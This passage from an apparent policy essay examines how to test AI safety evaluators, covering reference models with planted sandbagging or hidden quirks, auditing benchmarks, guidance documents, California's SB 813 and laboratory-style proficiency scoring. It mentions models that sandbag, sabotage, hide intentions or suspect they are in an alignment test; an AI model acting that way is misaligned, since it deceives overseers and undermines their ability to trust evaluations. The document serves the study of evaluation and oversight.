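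That makes 34 models. The UK team spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each, so 34 models would take more than 1,600 person-hours at that pace. At the pace of Anthropic's auditor, they would take about 14 person-hours, not counting the automated runs. A test of this size is therefore practical for automated auditors and for quick checks by people, but hardly practical for the slow investigations that detecting subtle sandbagging seems to require.

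Variants of one behaviour don't count as independent models in this calculation. An auditor who misses the preference for Russia's interests in one AuditBench model is more likely to miss it in the other three models that have it. If results on variants of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Running an auditor 16 times on each model measures how repeatable the auditor's results are but doesn't add behaviours.

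Pass marks also need to specify a level of access and a time limit. The UK team caught Cedar only once they could train the models, so an earlier test would have counted it as a miss. An evaluator who normally works through a developer's public interface should take the test that way. A second round with fresh models and full access would show how much the usual restrictions limit what the evaluator finds.

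### Planted properties and natural ones

The method used to plant a hidden property in an AI model can greatly affect how easy the property is to detect. A test might therefore reward evaluators for finding traces that the property wouldn't leave if the model had acquired it in ordinary training. Water testing doesn't have this problem, because lead added to a sample is no easier to detect than ordinary lead.

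Some planted properties are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 reference models with that of the originals they came from, as they read the first few words of random web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words like "culinary". An agent that could see these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted property less well.

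Other planted properties may be too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, which can make the model harder to investigate. In one published set of models, training on one-word answers left the models unable to explain their decisions, so auditors lost a useful clue. The paper lists 11 earlier projects that built models with planted behaviours. All of them measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully checked whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

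Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give the best evidence on how much the method of planting a property affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still did far better on some of these models than on others. No method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Planting the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is more like how a natural flaw would arise, often made it harder to find. Copying it from one model into another made it harder still.

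For sandbagging, the bias could make the test too easy or too hard. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal of its own. But they trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, and an evaluator couldn't catch it there. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* adds that the password-locked models may have been too similar to clean models that hadn't been well elicited.

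Giving every evaluator the same reference models may not be enough to rank them fairly. In AuditBench, interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. A test that used only the first kind of model would favour evaluators who rely on interpretability, and one that used only the second would favour those who rely on conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which is most like a future model with a real flaw.

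An unrepresentative test can still be informative if the organiser knows whether the hidden properties are easier or harder to find than those in real models. Anthropic's saboteurs were probably easier to catch than a model that hides its intentions, so an auditor who missed them would have a serious problem, while one who caught them has met only a minimum standard. When the properties are unusually well hidden, success is more informative than failure. For most reference models, the direction of the bias isn't known, which makes either result harder to interpret.

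Models with known natural flaws would avoid the problem, but there aren't many. Greenblatt and colleagues began locking capabilities because researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which elicitation had failed. Bloom's tenth behaviour, self-promotion, is a small exception, since the tool measured it in the ordinary Claude model, which nobody had deliberately trained to promote itself. Developers find flaws like this after release, and an organiser could collect the affected versions and mix them with models that have planted flaws. The organiser would need to keep evaluators from recognising the models and choose flaws that the public hadn't already read about.

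## What do current guidance, laws and accreditation schemes require of evaluators?

The guidance and laws of 2026 mostly require evaluators to record what they did, and some of the technical guidance also sets procedures. The main guides and California's new law on AI auditors don't require evaluators to show that their results are right by taking a test with known answers.

The hypothetical evaluator reported an attack success rate of 5% instead of 35% because it counted 60 of 200 replies as refusals, although they went on to give the harmful instructions. A documentation rule would make it state how it counted refusals. A procedural rule might make it have people read a sample of the replies. Under a rule that required proof of accuracy, someone would test it on replies that experts had already marked, and it would fail.

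### The main texts

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, announced in July that the international network of government institutes had completed its first best practice guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside evaluators, drawing on its members' work and on a draft from the US standards agency NIST. OpenAI had published its playbook for outside evaluations in May. Canada's innovation department, ISED, covers reporting in a post for the same network, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

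California has gone further than guidance with Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law sets up a way for the state to approve AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, reproduces the final text in *SB 813* (2026).

| Text | What the evaluator documents | What procedure it follows | How it shows that its results are right |
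|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guide | Logs, versions, settings and every change made during tuning | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring, small trial runs, reading transcripts | Checks its judge against human marks and compares early results with published scores |
| OpenAI's playbook | The claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for distorted results | A harness that suits the claim, and a review of samples in every assessment | Describes its own checks |
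| ISED's post | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Keeps some test data private | Discloses how far people checked automatic marks |
| California's SB 813 | Qualifications, proposed methods and an annual report | Depends on criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No requirement in the law |

### Records that others can check

OpenAI wants a report to begin with the claim the test supports, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim but poor evidence for another. For instance, comparing two models in one plain harness can't show what the weaker one could do in a better harness. For a claim about a model's full ability, OpenAI wants the evaluator to explain why its setup fairly represents a capable user's. If the evaluator gives each model its own best harness, the report should describe the result as a comparison of whole systems.

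The report should then explain how the evaluator looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. For example, the evaluator can check for contamination by seeing whether the model reproduces details of a task before starting to solve it.

OpenAI has an interest in these rules because its own models are being tested. Much of its advice works against that interest, since better harnesses and larger budgets make a model look more dangerous. But OpenAI also warns that evaluators who give an imagined attacker too large a budget can overstate the likelihood or severity of a safeguard failure. This is true, but developers and outside evaluators are most likely to disagree about how large a budget is too large. OpenAI recommends that evaluators define the attacker and the budget in their reports, which lets readers see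 the choice but doesn't settle whether it was realistic.

ISED asks evaluators to report more about the grader than most published evaluations include. The report should give the version and prompt of a language model grader, or the instructions given to human graders. ISED also wants confidence intervals in almost every report, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, each would need to answer about 600 for a 4-point gap to be statistically significant.

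The evaluator with the faulty refusal count could follow this advice and still mislead its readers, because it would report 5%, with an interval of about 3 to 9%, when the true figure is 35%. The interval describes how the result might change with other requests of the same kind, and the counting rule would make the same mistake on those too. ISED warns in its post that a judge that counts refusals can misclassify them systematically, and that human spot checks can catch the mistakes. But it asks evaluators to disclose how much checking people did, so an evaluator who did none could comply by saying so.

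Readers may also be unable to check much for themselves. ISED's default is openness, except for dangerous test material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. In the example, the evaluator would be right to keep the 60 harmful replies private. A specialist who read the public report might distrust the counting rule but couldn't show that it had failed. Records are therefore least useful to the public in tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities. ISED's solution is to share different amounts with different audiences, so a government institute could see the replies withheld from the public.

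The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model's version, the host, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Each log should also be labelled as a debugging run, a tuning run or the final test. These labels help guard against selective reporting. For example, if a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, an evaluator who ran the final test five times and reported only the best run would, on average, report about 56% rather than 50%. Anyone who inspected honestly labelled logs would find the other four runs, but the guide doesn't appoint anyone to inspect them.

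It also describes preregistration as best practice. Before setting up the model for testing, the evaluator writes down the planned experiments and drafts the report, and has both reviewed and approved. An evaluator who has committed to a grader in advance can't easily switch to a more convenient one after seeing the scores.

### Procedures, and the tests they leave out

The evaluator would probably have caught the refusal error if it had followed the Network's rule to check automatic scores against a sample of human marks. A random sample of 20 of its 200 replies would have included about six of the mixed ones, and the chance of it including none would have been about 1 in 2,000.

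The guide covers only automated evaluations that already exist, mainly of capabilities, because new evaluators are likely to start with those. It excludes safeguard testing, explicitly including automated refusal tests. It also excludes tests of agents, propensity evaluations, expert assessments of specialised work, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. It doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret results.

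That excludes much of the work that matters most for a release decision, such as agent tests of whether a model can break into a company's network and safeguard tests of whether a model's protections would stop a criminal. The Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to NIST and METR for the rest. The guide may still be a sensible place to start, since the arithmetic test in the 2024 pilot, which was well within the guide's scope, went wrong when a government institute ran it.

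Some of the procedures can also make results much less precise. Reserving 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score removes a bias, but it would leave only 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks. If a model solves about half of them, the standard error is 14 to 18 points, so the 95% interval would cover most of the range from 20 to 80%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Where experts have to write every task by hand, as they often do for dangerous capabilities, there may be no good way to divide a set of 40.

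Small evaluators can't afford to do everything in the guide, and the Network doesn't say which steps they should put first or whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A buyer who hears that a firm "follows the Network's guide" therefore doesn't know which parts the firm skipped.

NIST has written several drafts, each for a different kind of work. One of them, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. It covers language models and agent systems, but only when they are tested with automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until the end of March, and asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging. NIST seems not to have published a final version yet.

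In August NIST proposed a method for organisations that want to build their own tests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method that results in a series of events measuring whatever the organisation cares about. A hospital could get a far more relevant test this way than from a public benchmark, but it would lose an easy way to check its evaluator, because no other team would have a score on the same test.

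NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the newest draft, covers uplift, which the Network had left out. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Guidance is spreading to more kinds of evaluation, but a team testing a model this winter would mostly be working from drafts.

### The closest things to a known answer

When an evaluator checks its judge against human marks, it compares the judge's marks with a set of reference marks, much as in a proficiency test. Under the Network's guide, however, the evaluator itself draws the sample, arranges the human marks and decides how much agreement is enough. The guide sets no minimum, so a judge that missed half the harmful answers could pass if the evaluator was satisfied with a high overall agreement rate.

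The check also covers only the grader, so it can't reveal that the harness cut the model off before it had finished.

Another of the Network's checks is meant to detect a damaged or badly configured copy of the model. Before the full run, the evaluator tries the test on exploratory tasks and checks whether the results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations. If they differ substantially, the evaluator should investigate. However, the guide suggests only two to five exploratory tasks as a starting point.

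Five tasks are too few to detect faulty software reliably. On five arithmetic problems drawn at random, Singapore's faulty software from the 2024 pilot would have shown a perfect score 59% of the time, so the evaluator would usually have seen nothing wrong and continued. The corrected version would have shown a perfect score 82% of the time. A check on a few hundred problems would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

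Published scores are also a weaker reference than a known answer, particularly if they come from the developer. The developer may have made the same mistake as the evaluator, or put less effort into elicitation. An evaluator who finds a higher level of dangerous skill than the developer reported should look for an error, but the developer could be the one who made it.

European rules come closer to requiring proof. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives AI companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound under the test conditions, so the score reflects the model and not a fault in the setup.

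The evaluator with the refusal error could easily show reproducibility, since any team using the same counting rule would get the same 5%. The requirement for internal validity ought to expose the problem, since the score mostly reflects how some replies began, but that depends on what counts as demonstrating validity. An evaluator could truthfully write that the counting rule is standard in the field, but this would prove nothing about these 200 replies. Checking the rule against replies marked by experts would show within a day whether it had miscounted.

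### Approving evaluators in advance

Evaluators judge their own work under guidance, but under an approval scheme an outside body decides which evaluators are competent before they begin.

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving auditors and procedures for suspending them. According to GovBuddy's text of the law, an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and enough documents for the agency to verify the application. The agency must consider whether the applicant assesses risks and identifies the metrics behind its assessments, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

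A firm with well-qualified staff, a clear written method and no conflicts of interest could meet all of these criteria and still count refusals the wrong way. The agency would see the counting rule if the application described it in enough detail, but would need its own expert to recognise the danger.

The law leaves room for a practical test, because it defines an approved organisation as one with "demonstrated expertise" and its list of criteria is only a minimum. The agency could decide that organisations best demonstrate expertise by marking a set of transcripts or examining a reference model. It must consult evaluators, developers, academics and other groups, and its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers would probably want a say in any practical test, since they would have to work with the evaluators who passed it.

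Approval can also end, and the agency's procedures for this must take account of misrepresentation, poor documentation, conflicts of interest, security lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that raises reasonable doubts about competence. A badly wrong result might well raise such doubts, but only if the agency found out that it was wrong. Without a known answer or a second evaluation to compare it with, the agency might find out only after a model had caused harm.

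According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have given the approved bodies much more power. At first, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models as safe and withdraw the certificates when necessary. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version gave the work to a commission that would also have developed standards for how auditors assess models.

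The final law contains neither the presumption nor the duty to develop those standards. It focuses on choosing and supervising the organisations, and directs the agency to consider standards written by others. Companies don't have to hire an approved organisation. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

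Removing the presumption makes a bad evaluator less harmful. If a certificate had protected developers in court, they would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Removing the presumption also gives companies less reason to pay for an assessment. The first evidence on how the scheme is working will take time, because an organisation's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its approval. If the agency uses all the time it has, that evidence will not arrive until 2029.

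On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law on the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to the trade news site CIO Dive, it provides for a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the site that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more companies might have to be audited. OpenAI welcomed the laws but would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

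Other American lawmakers have considered similar schemes. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed a state technology commission to study a framework for independent verification and, if it recommended one, to examine whether the state could license the verifiers. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. In June, members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft that would require verification organisations to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).

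These plans leave the assessments to private organisations, partly because governments may lack the experts or speed to do all the testing themselves. But an agency that licenses evaluators still has to tell good ones from bad ones. Judging the methods in an application takes almost as much expertise as running an evaluation. Comparing an applicant's answers with a list of correct ones takes much less expertise, although somebody has to produce the list.

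Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It didn't release the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date for companies. Keeping the test questions secret would be reasonable, since it stops developers from training on them, but secrecy about the requirements for evaluators is harder to justify because an outside team can't prepare to meet requirements it can't read.

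The clearest case of a government-backed body planning to accredit AI testing firms is in Singapore. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, with a launch planned by the end of September, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, will accredit the firms. The foundation says it is starting the programme because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, so businesses struggle to find a capable one.

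The programme is for firms that try to jailbreak a customer's AI product and find its weaknesses before release, so it covers some of the work that the Network's guide leaves out. Its value will depend on what a firm has to show to earn accreditation, which the announcement doesn't set out. Jailbreak testing would also be one of the easier kinds of evaluation to check against known answers. The foundation could plant, say, ten weaknesses in a product, give that product to every applicant, and count how many each firm found.

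### Who pays, and who controls access

A competent evaluator may still have a reason to report good news. California's law allows the company under assessment to pay for the work at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The evaluator also can't depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company can't control the evaluator's conclusions.

These rules prevent a direct bargain over the result, but they still let a developer choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose two approved organisations charge the same fee, and one finds serious problems in twice as many models as the other. A developer who wants a clean report can hire the more lenient one, pay the ordinary rate, and hire it again next year without breaking the rules. The stricter firm may be more accurate, or it may raise more false alarms, and the agency couldn't tell which from the reports alone. If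 both firms had taken the same test with known answers, the agency would have some evidence. Another solution would be for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, but SB 813 doesn't provide for that.

Here too, ISED relies on disclosure. It wants evaluators to reveal their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge the risk of bias and decide whether they need another test. This seems a minimum. Readers who learn that the developer paid for the work know that bias is possible but not how large it is. Developers pay so often that careful and careless reports would carry the same disclosure.

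A bill in New York addresses a different pressure on evaluators, who might hesitate to criticise a likely future employer. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a state office would accredit verifiers and could withdraw the accreditation. It could also prohibit a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a time after they leave. However, few people have the skills for this work, and some of the best might refuse a job that temporarily barred them from the highest-paying employers.

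Under the same bill, the office would decide how much access verifiers need to meaningfully assess whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and developers would have to provide it. Without such a rule, developers usually decide how much access to give. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means. A developer could reasonably argue that ordinary use of the public interface qualifies, while an evaluator could just as reasonably ask to train the model.

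An evaluator's findings can depend on what access a developer chooses to give. OpenAI reports that since GPT-5 it has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception, sandbagging or awareness of a test. It does this by choice and could presumably stop. Without the traces, Apollo could not have found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was in an alignment test. Apollo would have seen only the correct answers, and its report would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

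More companies have promised access since then. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Access can't fix a poor method. The evaluator in the refusal example had all 200 replies on its own computers and still reported the wrong rate. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American plans by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes a more basic difficulty: even well-intentioned assessors find it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to measure.

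An approval also needs to state what access it assumes. If an agency approved a team that had caught a model sandbagging by training it, and a developer then gave the team only a public interface, the team's report would carry the agency's approval even though the agency had never tested the team with such limited access.

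## What would a credible conformance test consist of?

Nobody appears to run a complete test of this kind for AI safety evaluators. In November, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the field still lacks the standards and institutions, including proficiency tests, to establish evaluators' competence. Singapore introduced its accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on 14 October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which predate the launch, cover how a firm's claimed services compare with written guidelines, as well as its track record, finances and capacity, but don't mention items with known answers.

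Other projects already have some of what a conformance test needs. The government institutes have compared results, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise after the one in July 2025. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has a platform with non-public data and common scoring, but the platform tests models rather than evaluators. An organiser could combine this work with methods that chemistry laboratories and the computing industry already use. Several parts of the test need known answers, because an evaluator can follow a faulty rule perfectly and still get the wrong result.

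### How laboratories are tested

The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency tests, and ISO 13528 covers the statistical methods for those tests.

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes a typical round. The organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that all the portions are alike, and sends one to each laboratory. The laboratories analyse it with their ordinary methods and report by a deadline. The organiser reveals the assigned value and sends out scores only after that. Laboratories may not correct a result after submitting it, because the test also covers calculation and checking. Under that rule, Singapore's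 first arithmetic score in the 2024 pilot would have been final.

A laboratory with a poor score has to find the cause. ISO/IEC 17025, as quoted by the American accreditation body PJLA (2022), requires laboratories to analyse such results and use them to control and improve their work.

The usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the participant's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers good enough for the results' users. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* gives the conventional limits. A z-score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable.

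A second score takes account of how precise each side says its figure is:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

U_x and U_X are the expanded uncertainties of the participant's result and the assigned value. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range with about 95% coverage. The participant passes if E_n is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the assigned value for a model on a set of hacking tasks is 62%, σ is 4 points, and an evaluator reports 51%. Then z = −11/4 = −2.75, which is questionable but not a failure. If the evaluator reported an uncertainty of 5 points and the organiser's is 3, then E_n = −11/√34 ≈ −1.9, which is a clear failure because the evaluator said its figure was good to within 5 points and it was off by 11.

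The organiser needs both scores. The same evaluator could have passed on E_n by reporting an uncertainty of 11 points, but its z-score would still have been −2.75. Thompson and colleagues advise chemistry schemes not to ask for uncertainties, since σ already expresses the precision that everyone needs. That advice suits AI evaluators less well, because a decision near a safety threshold can depend on the margin of error in the report.

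In this example, an expanded uncertainty of 3 points means a standard uncertainty of 1.5, which is more than 0.3σ, the point at which Eurachem recommends including it in the denominator. The adjusted score, z′, is −11/√(4² + 1.5²), or −2.6, which is still a warning, like the original score. Thompson and colleagues would rather label the original score provisional, because z′ hides a poor assigned value.

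The choice of σ determines how demanding the test is. If the organiser used the spread of the participants' own results, about 95% of them would look acceptable in every round, however bad they all were. The organiser should instead base σ on the decision the result will support. In the earlier release-threshold example, the developer and the institute were 6.5 points apart. With σ at 4, an error of that size gets a z-score of 1.6 and passes. For that error to be unacceptable, σ would have to be about 2.2 points or less, and the test would need enough tasks or repeats to keep chance variation well below that.

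### Five checks

| Check | What the organiser sends | What the evaluator returns | What counts as a pass | A known failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts | Finished outputs whose correct scores it knows | A score for each, or "unreadable" | No parsing errors, and a grader within separate limits for misses and false alarms | Correct arithmetic answers that software failed to extract |
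| Served model | Fixed prompts and settings | Raw replies and request logs | All settings work, and scores match the reference within a margin | A host that ignores the reasoning setting |
| Baseline run | An open model, tasks and a fixed setup | A score, its uncertainty and the logs | z from −2 to 2, and E_n between −1 and 1 | A harness that loses the answer options |
| Blind items | Models with and without a planted property | A finding for each model | Enough planted properties caught and few clean models flagged | Confident accusations against clean models |
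| Written report | A list of required details | The report and the records behind it | Every detail present and consistent with the logs | Settings that nobody can reproduce |

The evaluator should have to pass each check separately. Thompson and colleagues warn that a combined score can hide a laboratory's repeated failure at one kind of analysis. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that approval cover defined categories of work, so a team approved to test classroom tutors couldn't use that approval to sell cyber evaluations.

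### Stored transcripts

The evaluator first runs the organiser's transcripts through the same parser and grader that it uses for real assessments. This check comes first because it needs no model and because a scoring fault would make all later results unreliable.

The set should contain awkward answers as well as typical ones. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic measurements of agents, found that Llama left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, but stated the correct value in a sentence in 17 of them. A parser that looked only for the line would have missed those 17 answers, lowering the score by 2 percentage points. The specification has to define whether an answer in a sentence counts, since an evaluator could reasonably treat the missing line as a failure to follow instructions. Once that rule is set, a parser should get every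 item right, because it gives the same result each time and any mistake is a fault that somebody can fix.

Graders need some tolerance, and the transcripts for testing them should meet the requirements given earlier for grader tests.

The test should include some damaged transcripts, such as ones with a missing tool result or the wrong model's name in the log. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate computers, separates four outcomes when it tests its evaluator with corrupted evidence. The evaluator can detect the corruption, accept the corrupted evidence as clean, fail to reach the expected verdict without accepting the evidence, or reject sound evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 records are damaged. An evaluator detects 30 of the 40, reaches no verdict on six, accepts four, and wrongly rejects five of the sound records. It handled 85 records correctly, but the four damaged records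 it accepted matter most because they would enter a real result unnoticed.

*EnvOS* also shows how hard it is to get independent test items. The researchers built the cases for two of the challenges themselves, and a different AI agent designed the cases for the third. The paper does not equate this with testing by an independent research team, and it describes its evaluator as tested within stated bounds, not as correct in general.

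### The served model

Moonshot AI, which develops the openly available Kimi K2 models, investigated the companies that host them after users reported strange benchmark scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the cases to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between the company's own interface and other hosts.

Moonshot's vendor verifier has six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the right settings, and it must pass before the others run. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross faults, and another covers a wider range of images. Difficult mathematics problems, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, expose damage from compression and memory faults that short answers would hide. The last two checks cover tool calls and a long programming task. Moonshot publishes reference scores, such as 98.4% on the mathematics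 problems, averaged over 32 runs. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

To test tool calls, the verifier sends the host a fixed set of prompts and compares the model's calls with those from Moonshot's own interface, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the model made 1,958 calls through the official interface and 1,703 through the host Fireworks. All the calls through Fireworks had a valid format, so checking the format alone would have missed that the model made 13% fewer calls there.

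The verifier therefore also uses F1 to measure whether the model called tools on the same prompts as the official interface. Even if the official interface also made a call on every prompt behind the 1,703 calls, F1 would be only 93%. Moonshot's minimum is 73%, which leaves plenty of room for random variation. A minimum of 100% would be useless because a model with random sampling doesn't always make the same choice twice.

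A poor result can lead directly to a repair. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer using the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for running models. The resulting advice was to use copies of the model with a newer chat template, the format that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

Closed models are harder to check because the developer supplies both the model and any reference replies. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, handles this by treating the host's hidden internals as part of the system under test. An evaluator can do the same by reporting the access route and dates with the model's name. It can also resend the fixed prompts at the end to check whether the model changed during the evaluation. Prompts that distinguish one model from another might have exposed the fault in Gringras's study, where an older Gemini model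 answered in place of a newer one.

### A baseline run on an open model

Once the evaluator has the right model and a working scorer, the baseline run tests the rest of its setup. The organiser sends the model file, the tasks, a harness and a budget. The evaluator runs the tasks with that harness and then with its own. A bad score with the organiser's harness means the evaluator didn't reproduce the setup, while a low score only with the evaluator's own harness suggests under-elicitation.

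The organiser must first ensure that every participant gets an equivalent test. Thompson and colleagues advise chemists to analyse at least ten portions of a batch in duplicate, and to accept variation between portions of up to 0.3σ. Participants in an AI test would run identical copies of a model file on different computers, so if σ is 4 points, the tasks should give averages within about 1.2 points of each other on the machines they are likely to use. The specification therefore has to fix memory and time limits, because changing them moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment.

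One model may not be enough. Aoki, Leão and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing*, analysed a round in which eight Brazilian laboratories measured the power of the same engine at several speeds. Their model allows each laboratory both a constant error and an error that grows with the quantity:

result = α + β × true value + random error

A perfect laboratory has α = 0 and β = 1. In a hypothetical AI version, three open models have assigned values of 20%, 50% and 80%, and an evaluator reports 20%, 44% and 68%, which fits α = 4 and β = 0.8. The evaluator's result matches the assigned value for the weakest model but is 12 points too low for the strongest. A harness that hit a length limit on long tasks could produce this pattern, because a weak model would get stuck before reaching the limit.

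### Blind items

In most proficiency tests, participants know they are being tested but don't know the answer. Thompson and colleagues concede that knowing about the test encourages laboratories to make a special effort, which is hard for organisers to detect. Occasionally the test material arrives through an ordinary customer, so the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested. Kalkar and colleagues propose both kinds of test for AI evaluators, with test cases hidden in routine work where feasible, as some forensic laboratories do.

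A developer could help run a hidden test by commissioning an ordinary evaluation and supplying a reference model with planted properties instead of its next release. The evaluator would have to agree in advance that this might happen. If the evaluator caught most planted properties in announced tests but few in hidden ones, its ordinary work would be worse than its announced test results suggested.

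By the earlier calculation, a reasonable test needs 34 models, half of them clean. An organiser who sent two planted and two clean models every quarter would need more than two years to send them all, and the evaluator's methods would have changed by then.

A graded series gives more information from fewer models. The organiser could send the evaluator models that hide 40, 20, 10 and 5 points of their performance on a set of tasks, and report the smallest loss the evaluator reliably detects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a company that tested its own verification tool in a similar way, with a detection limit for each of four families of faults. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. The test didn't cover faults in AI agents, and the company assessed its own tool, but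 the format would suit an AI evaluator well.

### The written report

For the last check, the evaluator writes a report on its baseline run and blind items, as it would for a customer. A checker who took no part in the run lists the settings using only the report, compares them with the logs, and then recalculates the main result from the individual scores. The UK AI Security Institute recommends report templates to make results replicable, and a template would also make this check quick.

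*IBIB* answers such a checklist honestly. It goes through a public list of good practices for agent benchmarks and marks some items "partial" or "no". For instance, it did not test an agent that does nothing, which would have shown whether the scoring gives credit for no work. A report that admits a few gaps can be more useful than one that claims to meet every item without evidence.

Even a complete report may not reveal a fault in the analysis. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of safety benchmarks and found five kinds of pipeline failure that weren't visible in the reported numbers. When they applied six checks before accepting a result as confirmed, none of their results qualified. The study covered only two models and five benchmarks, but it's a good reason to inspect the logs as well as the report.

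Kalkar and colleagues suggest three verdicts for reviews of this kind: accepted, accepted with corrections, and materially deficient. An evaluator that left out a version number could just get a deadline for adding it. If the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

### Setting the assigned value

The organiser knows the right answer for a transcript it wrote or a property it planted in a model. Chemists similarly add a measured amount of a substance to clean material. This works well for liquids, but Thompson and colleagues warn that in a solid sample the added substance may be more loosely bound than the natural kind, and so too easy to recover. Planted properties in AI models can likewise be easier to find than natural ones.

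Nobody knows the true score for a baseline run, but one option is to estimate it from the results of a few expert laboratories. In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes' corrected arithmetic scores average 95.8%, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 points. If σ were 2 points, Singapore's first score would have had a z-score of −2.95, which is a strong warning but not quite a failure. Testing Singapore's parser on stored transcripts would have exposed the fault.

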